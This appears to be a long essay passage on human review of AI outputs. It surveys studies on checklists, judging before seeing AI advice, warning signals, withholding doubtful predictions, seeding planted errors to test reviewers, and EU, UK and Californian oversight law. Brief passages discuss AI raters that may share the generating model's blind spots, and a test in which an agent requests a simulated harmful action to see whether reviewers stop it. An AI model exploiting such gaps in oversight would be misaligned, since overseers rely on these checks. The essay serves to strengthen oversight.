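| Item | What the reviewer records | Does it need legal expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open every case and statute the memo cites | Where each one is | No |
| 2. Find every quotation in its source | The next sentence in the source | No |
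| 3. Compare names, dates and sums with the client's documents | The document and page | No |
| 4. Look up whether a later court has overruled each case | The database's answer | Only if the answer is mixed |
| 5. Decide whether each case supports the memo's point | The passage that supports it | Yes |
| 6. Decide whether the facts of each case are close enough to the client's | The main difference | Yes |
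| 7. Look for cases and arguments the memo leaves out | Anything missing | Yes |

The first four items prevent omissions. A reviewer who would have opened five of the eight cited cases on a busy afternoon now has to open all eight. The order saves work, because a reviewer doesn't need to decide whether a case supports the memo if the case doesn't exist. The middle column makes it harder to tick "quotations checked" without checking, because the reviewer has to find each quotation in its source to copy out the sentence that follows it.

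A junior lawyer can follow the last three instructions exactly and still get the answers wrong. The seventh instruction is the hardest because nothing in the memo shows what is missing. A radiologist has the same problem when the AI tool doesn't mark a bleed.

How much a checklist narrows the gap between reviewers therefore depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose a strong reviewer catches 90% of every type of error and a weak one 40%, and the first four items raise both to 95% on the errors they cover. If those are 60% of all errors, the weak reviewer's overall catch rate rises to 73% and the strong one's to 93%. If they are 20%, the rates rise to 51% and 91%. An AI system that gets better at checking its own citations will make fewer of the errors that a checklist helps with most.

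*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the same limit. The researchers asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and planted errors in them. Much like a checklist, every screen listed the rules for a correct figure, including that it must cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

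People caught 82% of the AI's wrong digits and about 77% of the figures it had taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding one of the rules. On another table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Everyone saw the rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the list helped, but seeing a rule was clearly not enough to let people apply it.

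### Checklists in surgery

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres. In a 2009 study, Haynes and colleagues followed eight hospitals around the world as they adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams stopped at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

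The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. The teams already knew how to do these steps but had often left out at least one, which is the kind of failure a checklist should prevent.

Improvements were much smaller when a whole health system adopted the checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

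There are several possible explanations for the difference:

- The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams introduced the checklist with training. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it, which gave them a reason to complete the form whether or not anyone paid attention.
- Ontario's surgical teams may have been omitting fewer steps to begin with, so the checklist had less to correct.
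- The 2009 study compared two periods without a separate group of hospitals that didn't use the checklist. Other improvements, or the presence of observers, may have produced some of the gain.
- Ontario's results rule out a halving of deaths but leave room for a modest reduction.

The first explanation matters most for AI review. Reviewers will complete checklists if their organisation counts them, but the count does not show whether they did the checks, so the organisation needs another measure. The comparison with surgery is limited because a surgical team is mostly confirming its own preparations, while a reviewer of AI output is looking for mistakes in work they did not produce, and those mistakes may be convincing.

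### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the AI's, then decide whether to change it. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case for themselves. It is meant to help them treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence instead of as a starting point. Unlike in blind second review, the same person sees both answers and makes the final decision.

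Early results were encouraging. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing, including this one, on people choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with an AI's help. With cognitive forcing, people followed wrong advice less often than when they just saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But it mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants disliked the designs that worked best.

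A later test with medical participants found no benefit from having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half listened to the recording and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

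The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound-wave pictures also came from different recordings than the sounds, another sign to participants that something was wrong.

Average accuracy after seeing the AI's answer fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The AI was wrong every time, so these figures are also the share of its errors that participants caught. Half of the recordings were normal, so 52% is about what people would get by guessing.

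The 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. That range still makes a substantial benefit unlikely, at least when the AI fails completely.

The initial answers of participants who judged first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the AI's answer, so they must have abandoned correct answers of their own. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. That would have been sensible if the AI had still been that accurate.

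The two experiments differ in many ways, so they don't necessarily conflict. Choosing ingredients is easier than classifying heart murmurs, and people who are sure of an answer have a better reason to keep it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer also scored no higher than those who saw it first.

Recording a reviewer's first answer may still be useful to the organisation. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital could have detected the change by comparing reviewers' first answers with the AI's. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with the AI on 30% of cases if it is 90% accurate, and on 45% if its accuracy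 drops to 60%. The hospital could investigate that rise even if no individual reviewer had noticed a problem. Judging first also gives reviewers practice at the original task, which may protect against deskilling, but it takes longer.

### Warnings about doubtful advice

A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning as a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of them.

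Half of the physicians also saw how accurately ChatGPT had diagnosed patients in standard tests, along with a coloured signal for each recommendation. Three AI models rated each recommendation, and the colour depended on their average rating. According to the trial's registration, red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant one above that but below 100%, and green meant 100%.

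Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on each of those rose by about 15 points. In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, flawed advice lowered average scores by about 14 points, so the nudge might recover roughly half of that loss. However, the two trials used different cases and different AI models.

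The nudge combined two changes, so the result doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the coloured signals caused the effect. The signals seem more likely to help, because they show physicians which recommendations to doubt. Their value depends on whether the AI models rating the recommendations can spot the errors. Models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has planted, yet miss one that they would make themselves. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that had written the recommendations. If all three made the same mistake, a wrong recommendation could get a green signal, which might make physicians less careful than they would be with no signal.

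Half of the recommendations were wrong, so extra suspicion had little chance to do harm. In a clinic where only 2% of recommendations are wrong, frequent red signals on sound advice could cause more errors than they prevent by leading physicians to override that advice, or could teach physicians to ignore the signals.

### Telling reviewers who is responsible

Organisations often try to make reviewers more careful by telling them they are responsible for the result. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 physicians in a simulated clinic. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

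One group was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and another was told that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group was reminded about responsibility when its members disagreed with the AI. The control group received no message about responsibility.

Full responsibility made almost no difference, with 59.6% of final diagnoses correct compared with 59.2% in the control group. With equal responsibility, 49.6% were correct, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The reminders raised the figure to 71.7%, which was 12.5 points above the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

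The result for full responsibility gives some reason to doubt that liability makes reviewers competent, but it isn't conclusive because participants in a simulation can't be sued. The gain from reminders is harder to interpret as evidence about oversight. The AI produced its own diagnoses, and Liu and Wu don't describe planting any errors or report how often the AI was right. Physicians who received reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so much of their gain may have come from accepting good advice. Accepting more of it would lower the false override rate without raising the catch rate.

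A reminder at the point of disagreement also can't help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. In this trial, a physician whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who would correctly answer 90% of the cases the AI gets wrong without help is reminded in 90% of those cases, while one who would correctly answer 40% is reminded in only 40%, so the weaker reviewer gets less help.

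### Withholding doubtful advice

If wrong advice misleads people, an AI system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. This is known as selective prediction. Developers have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that when the system withholds advice, people will decide as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. They read about patients with severe breathing difficulties and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. In the next six, half of them saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to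 the clinician, but still showed its other predictions for the same patient.

The clinicians' decisions on the conditions where the AI was unreliable came out as follows:

| | Correct decisions | Failed to treat a condition the patient had | Treated a condition the patient didn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

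Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Some clinicians may have assumed that patients didn't have conditions the AI didn't mention, although they had all confirmed beforehand that this didn't follow. The conditions the AI mentioned may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients, so a hospital could improve its clinicians' average accuracy by withholding predictions and still put patients at greater risk.

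Withholding predictions would probably work less well in practice than in the experiment. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real system has to rely on an estimate of which predictions are wrong, so it will show some errors made with high confidence and hide some correct predictions that a weak reviewer needed.

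### The effort of correcting

In many workflows, approving an output takes one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation or supplying the right answer, so reviewers who want to save effort have a reason to approve.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, but the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

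The extra effort seems to have made reviewers less willing to object. Of the seven scored figures, four were wrong and three were right, so for accuracy not to fall, the false override rate must have dropped by at least a third more percentage points than the catch rate did. If reviewers behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 10% of the time, the extra effort would clearly make the final results more accurate, but not necessarily safer if missed errors do much more harm than false overrides do.

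An organisation can therefore adjust how readily reviewers object by changing how much work an objection takes. For example, a hospital that wanted radiologists to dismiss suspected bleeds only on strong evidence might ask for a written reason for each dismissal. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people flag wrong outputs and others correct them. That would remove the first group's reason to avoid objecting, since they would not have to make the corrections. But if the second group can also decide that nothing is wrong, an error is corrected only when both reviewers recognise it, so a weak reviewer in either position lowers the catch rate.

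Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus, but this half was no more accurate than the other. The bonus was small, and most people had little chance of winning it. Many may also have been trying already, and paying them more wouldn't have taught them the rules they didn't understand.

### Which reviewers benefit

Procedures most clearly help weak reviewers when they replace part of the judgement with something anyone can do, such as opening a cited case. A reliable warning that points to the doubtful claim may do the same. Judging first and reminders at the point of disagreement depend on the quality of the reviewer's own answer, so they should mainly help people who can already do the task but defer too easily. The heart-sound experiment suggests that even those people need more than a chance to answer first. In that experiment, neither professional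 experience nor self-rated skill changed the results.

The evidence is mixed on which clinicians benefit most from withholding AI advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used AI tools at work lost 9 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, and recovered all 9 when those predictions were withheld. Those who hadn't used such tools lost 12 points and recovered only 3. But when the clinicians were divided by length of training, the less trained group gained more. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points and recovered 13, while physicians lost 10 and recovered 2.

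Familiarity with AI may help people understand that an AI's silence isn't a diagnosis, while medical training may help them resist bad advice in the first place. This explanation would fit both results, but the comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences between groups were due to chance. The clinicians who had used AI were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. The larger share of physicians doesn't easily explain why this group recovered so well, though, because physicians as a whole recovered little.

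The nudge trial's overall gain doesn't show whether weaker physicians benefited more, although the researchers planned to compare physicians by experience. A warning can show a weak reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to work out the right answer. If they can't, the procedure should let them stop the output and pass the case to someone who can.

Software can do some of the checks that need no expertise. A program can test whether every case cited in a legal memo exists and block the memo's release if one doesn't. That would protect clients from a careless reviewer more reliably than a checklist, and leave reviewers more time for the questions that need a lawyer. The errors that still reached reviewers would then mostly be the ones that weak reviewers are worst at catching.

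## Selecting, testing and assigning reviewers

An organisation can limit the damage a weak reviewer does by setting a minimum standard and letting no one below it review alone. Enforcing it requires an entry test, enough regular practice, repeat tests and a plan for people who fall short. Breast screening programmes already have most of these, and airports test their baggage screeners by showing them fake threats during ordinary shifts.

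### A minimum standard

An entry test should use the system's own outputs, in the software the reviewer will use and at the speed the job requires. A course certificate is not a substitute, since nearly all the staff who took the half-day face-comparison course believed they had improved when they hadn't.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets a stricter condition for people who review AI-written code and security decisions. They should be able to do the task without the machine, as measured by the share of seeded faults they catch unaided. This test measures whether people know the subject, but not whether they will overrule the machine when it is wrong. A radiologist who finds 90% of bleeds alone may find far fewer after an AI tool has wrongly marked the scans as clear. A hospital could test its radiologists with and without the tool, and treat a much lower score when the tool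 is wrong as a sign of automation bias. Ghanem's condition would also exclude people who can check work they couldn't have produced, such as a manager who tests a payroll program against last month's pay.

The pass mark depends on how often the system is wrong. The tenth reviewer in the invented team catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer cuts the error rate to 7.8%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the rate falls only to 4.9%, and if it is wrong 4% of the time, the rate rises to 4.3%. An organisation therefore has to reconsider its pass mark whenever it updates the system, and the mark has to cover both the reviewer's catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides.

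Regular practice is easier to check than skill. US federal rules require physicians to read 240 mammograms under supervision before reading alone, and at least 960 every two years after that. Those who fall below the minimum must read more under supervision before they resume. England's screening programme expects 5,000 cases a year, about ten times the US minimum. In 2011, Buist and colleagues found that American radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but found a similar share of cancers. A minimum volume may therefore lower the false override rate without raising the catch rate much.

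A volume rule for AI review could easily backfire, because reviewers could meet it by approving thousands of outputs unread. It would make more sense to count the cases in which reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Ghanem recommends scheduling unaided practice, which would also help prevent deskilling.

Repeat tests show whether the skill has lasted. Readers in the English programme take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they read sets of about 60 difficult cases and see how they compare with colleagues. The US rules require each clinic to follow up its positive mammograms and review the results for each physician, but they don't set a minimum accuracy.

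When a reviewer falls below the standard, the organisation should first look for the cause. Someone with twice the usual caseload may need fewer cases, and someone who recognises errors but won't object may need a manager's backing. If the problem is skill, the reviewer can work under supervision while retraining, then take a new test with unfamiliar cases. If the reviewer still falls below the standard, the organisation should move them to other work.

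### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message telling the screener either that the threat they reported was fictitious or that they missed one. Airports can therefore test screeners on threats that they might otherwise never see in their careers.

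A hospital could do the same with its AI tool for head scans:

1. It collects mistakes the tool has made, including missed bleeds as well as false alarms. Someone outside the team confirms the right answer for each.
2. It adds these cases to the ordinary worklist under fictional names, at a rate of perhaps one in 100. They carry the tool's usual markings and draft report, so that nothing gives them away.
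3. The software keeps every seeded case out of real patients' records, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. The hospital records whether the reviewer corrected the error, stopped it, or expressed doubt and let it through. Only the first two count as catches.
5. It also counts how often the reviewer overrode outputs that later results showed to be correct.
6. It shows the reviewer each missed error soon afterwards, while they can still remember the case.

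A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see a seeded error every two days, so collecting 20 would take about 40 working days. The extra reading takes 1% of the radiologist's time, but preparing convincing cases could take much longer. If the tool is itself wrong 1% of the time, seeding doubles the number of errors reviewers see. That may keep them more alert, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

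Tests during ordinary work can also reveal problems that an exam would miss. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They might well have passed an entry test, but seeded errors would have measured their work as they actually did it.

### What 20 seeded errors can show

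Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but the reviewer may have been lucky or unlucky. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%, but at one seeded error every two days, that test would take well over a year.

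A pass mark of 16 out of 20 would work better for some decisions than for others:

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.03% |

The test would almost certainly identify the weak reviewer in the invented team. It would be much worse at telling a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 80%. There is also about a one in three chance that at least one of the nine strong reviewers would fail, so no one should lose their job over a single bad result.

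Letting people who fail the test try again weakens the standard. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would pass at least one of two tests 42% of the time. If the hospital gave everyone both tests and required 32 catches out of 40, the same reviewer would pass only 11% of the time, while a strong reviewer would still pass 98%. Airports face the same problem, and in 2005 Hofer and Schwaninger concluded that they should pool a large number of projected threats before judging an individual screener.

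The uncertainty grows when the hospital divides results by type of error, as Ghanem recommends. If the 20 seeded errors are split evenly among four types, and a reviewer catches four of the five missed bleeds, the interval for that reviewer's detection rate on missed bleeds is 38% to 96%. The hospital may have to test reviewers separately on rare, dangerous errors, using more examples.

False overrides deserve at least as much attention. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly overrides 9 of 300 correct outputs, or 3%. The interval runs only from 1.6% to 5.6%, but if the system is wrong 5% of the time and every mistake counts equally, that range is wide enough to decide whether review helps. With a catch rate of 80%, the error rate after review would be 2.5% at the lower figure and 6.3% at the higher one. With false overrides held at 3%, moving the catch rate across its whole interval, from 58%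 to 92%, would lower the error rate only from 4.9% to 3.3%. A programme that seeds errors but doesn't check correct outputs would therefore fail to measure the false override rate, which is the more important of the two.

### Seeded errors and real ones

A reviewer may catch planted errors more easily than the system's own. Someone who plants an error by changing a figure in an AI-written report may leave the surrounding explanation unchanged, so the two no longer agree. When the system makes its own mistake, it may write an explanation that is consistent with the wrong figure.

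Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. If a reviewer misses 40% of the system's own errors and 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and twice as many errors get through as expected from the seeded test. Ghanem's paper is conceptual, and nobody seems to have measured this ratio for human reviewers in routine work.

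Measuring how many errors a reviewer misses would be expensive. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer misses 20% of its errors, only about four in every 1,000 approved outputs are wrong. The organisation would have to recheck almost 5,000 approved outputs to find 20 errors. It could instead wait for errors to come to light, such as when a patient returns with a missed bleed, but those errors may not be typical.

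Planting the system's past mistakes in the test should make it more realistic, but this leaves out errors that nobody has recognised. An update may also have removed some of the old mistakes and introduced new ones. Ghanem advises organisations to keep their test cases secret and change them often, in case an attacker learns them. Reviewers could also learn to recognise repeated cases.

Skill on test images may not carry over to the whole job. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers went through real checkpoints, where staff also had to search bags and people, so a high score on test images would be weak evidence that the checkpoint worked. An organisation that uses AI agents could run a similar exercise by having an agent request a simulated harmful action and checking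 whether anyone stops it.

Artificial tests can also make people look worse than they are. In 2008, Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory and compared the results with their readings in the clinic. The radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. In the seeded cancer-screening study described earlier, by contrast, radiologists missed more in ordinary work. It is therefore hard to predict whether an artificial test will overstate or understate performance, which is a good reason to seed errors into the job itself.

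### Whom to train first

As shown earlier, if outputs are assigned at random, raising the catch rate of the invented team's weak reviewer from 40% to 90% would cut the team's misses from 15% to 10%. Raising the other nine reviewers' rates from 90% to 95% would cut misses almost as much, to 10.5%.

The first plan, which trains only the weak reviewer, may be harder than the second, which trains nine people, because that reviewer would have to cut their misses to a sixth of the current level. The training studies give little reason to expect that from a short course.

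A fairer comparison assumes that a course halves any reviewer's misses. Training the weak reviewer would then lower the team's miss rate by 3 percentage points, while training one strong reviewer would lower it by 0.5. A second course for the weak reviewer would lower it by another 1.5 points and a third by 0.75, which is still more than a strong reviewer's first course would. Under that assumption, the department should keep training the weak reviewer until they miss fewer errors than their colleagues do.

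If caseloads differ, the department should multiply each reviewer's miss rate by the number of errors they see. A strong reviewer who sees seven times as many errors as the weak one is the better choice for the first course. The calculation also fails if the weak reviewer can't improve, in which case more courses would waste the hospital's money.

The department could also take the weak reviewer off the rota and share their cases among the other nine, who would each read about 11% more. If the nine still missed 10%, the team's miss rate would fall to 10% at once. If the extra work raised their miss rate to 15%, the team would miss as much as before, with one fewer reviewer.

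### Sending hard cases to stronger reviewers

Assigning cases by difficulty can help a team catch more errors without making any reviewer more skilled. Suppose two members of a team of ten are specialists. Each reviewer catches 90% of the errors in ordinary cases. In hard cases, which make up a fifth of the work and contain a fifth of the errors, each specialist catches 80% and each of the others catches 30%.

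The team misses 20% of errors if it assigns cases at random, but 12% if the specialists take all the hard cases. Everyone reads as many cases as before, but the specialists now spend their whole day on hard ones.

The gain depends on recognising hard cases before anyone has reviewed them. If the team can pick out only half of them, it misses about 16% of errors. An AI system's own confidence is a poor guide when the system is confidently wrong, so its known weaknesses may work better. For example, a hospital whose tool is known to do worse on blurred scans and on scans of patients who have had brain surgery could send all of those to a specialist.

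Specialists are also scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2023 census that the UK had about 30% fewer radiologists than it needed. Delays grow quickly when a specialist is nearly always busy. In the simplest queueing model, if cases take ten minutes on average and the specialist is busy 80% of the time, cases wait an average of 40 minutes. At 95%, the average wait is more than three hours, which is too long for a patient who may be bleeding inside the skull.

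Over time, the other eight reviewers would also lose practice on hard cases, and the department would have nobody to replace the specialists when they retire. It could let the others read some hard cases first and have a specialist check their work, but that would use up the time that routing was meant to save.

A small hospital may have no specialist. If it removed its only reviewer for missing 60% of errors and nobody took over, its patients would be worse off. A group of hospitals could pool their scans so that patients at every site have the same chance of getting a strong reviewer. But a remote reviewer may know less about the patient and may not be able to speak to the doctor who ordered the scan.

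### Passing a case on, or refusing it

Reviewers sometimes suspect an error they can't correct. They may still stop it if they can pass the case to an expert.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A weak reviewer corrects 20 of the errors, has doubts about another 15 and accepts the rest. With no one to ask, the reviewer accepts the doubtful ones too, and the catch rate is 40%. Sending the doubtful ones to an expert who gets 90% of them right raises the catch rate to 67%.

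The reviewer will also doubt some correct outputs. If they refer 5% of the 950 correct ones as well, the expert receives about 63 cases, roughly three-quarters of them correct, and catches 13 or 14 more errors. That is nearly five expert reviews for each extra error, which is worthwhile for suspected brain bleeds but probably not for spelling mistakes in an internal memo.

The organisation must also decide what happens to an output while the expert is busy. If the output takes effect after an hour without an answer, referring it to the expert may achieve nothing. Holding it back is safer when delay does little harm. A hospital can't hold back an urgent scan, so it needs a second person on call.

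Reviewers also need the power to reject outputs and the time to use it. A legal commentary published by Mondaq points out that a reviewer who can in theory reject an output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day has much less real authority than one with the time and support to disagree. Ghanem treats time as a condition for review. If a competent person would need longer than the job allows, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It should either limit the AI to reversible actions or not automate the task.

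*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and clear ways to override a system or refer a case. It also recommends that organisations protect reviewers who use their own judgement. I would extend that protection to reviewers who decline a case because they don't know enough to check it.

 Weak reviewers are the ones most likely to need it, and a penalty for admitting ignorance would teach them to approve.

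### What the law asks of a reviewer

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has imposed a general duty of AI literacy on organisations that supply or use AI. They originally had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. One reason given in the preamble is the burden on smaller companies. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had first proposed to remove the duty from organisations altogether.

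Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns design. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since most of the engineering students who had only heard a warning about the spacecraft aid overlooked its first miss.

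Article 14's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, mentioned earlier, requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority, so one qualified person isn't enough. But the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets one of the two be the person operating the system. The article doesn't expressly require the second person to judge before learning the first person's answer, so the two checks may not be independent.

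EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule also doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be, because under the Act that is verification, not identification.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how to measure it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof, which doesn't show whether the people assigned to the job can do it.

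The Omnibus delayed these requirements for human oversight but didn't change them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, biometrics and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged AI tool without ever having to comply with Article 26.

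McClune complains that nobody explains how to provide or enforce the competence the Act demands. The Act's text does not explain this, but the Commission's guidelines may still do so, since the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects they must cover.

UK law addresses reviewers' competence indirectly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and significant decisions of that kind require extra safeguards. Under the data protection regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. The guidance doesn't set a minimum catch rate or other score.

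California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Under the rules, a technology doesn't count as replacing human decision-making if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is more specific than the EU's "necessary competence", but a business could still claim that its reviewers know how to interpret the output without testing them.

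None of these laws sets a measurable standard of skill. The closest is the EU's requirement for two people, which sets the number of reviewers but gives no way to measure their skill. The US mammography rules do set numerical requirements for training and practice, but not for accuracy.

A single legal minimum for the share of errors reviewers catch would probably be a mistake. A reviewer may catch 90% of one system's errors and 40% of another's, and a company could meet any target by planting obvious errors or by hiring people who object to everything. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a more workable approach, in which organisations explicitly test reviewing power, partly by measuring how many planted errors people detect. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the practical capacity to judge independently.

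A regulator could require such tests without fixing one pass mark for every system. Each organisation would have to report its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, with the uncertainty in each, and explain why they were good enough for the harm at stake. It would also have to report its lowest individual reviewer scores, since an average could hide them. For common tasks, the regulator could supply the test cases, much as PERFORMS gives breast-screening readers the same mammograms, so that an organisation couldn't pass by choosing easy ones.
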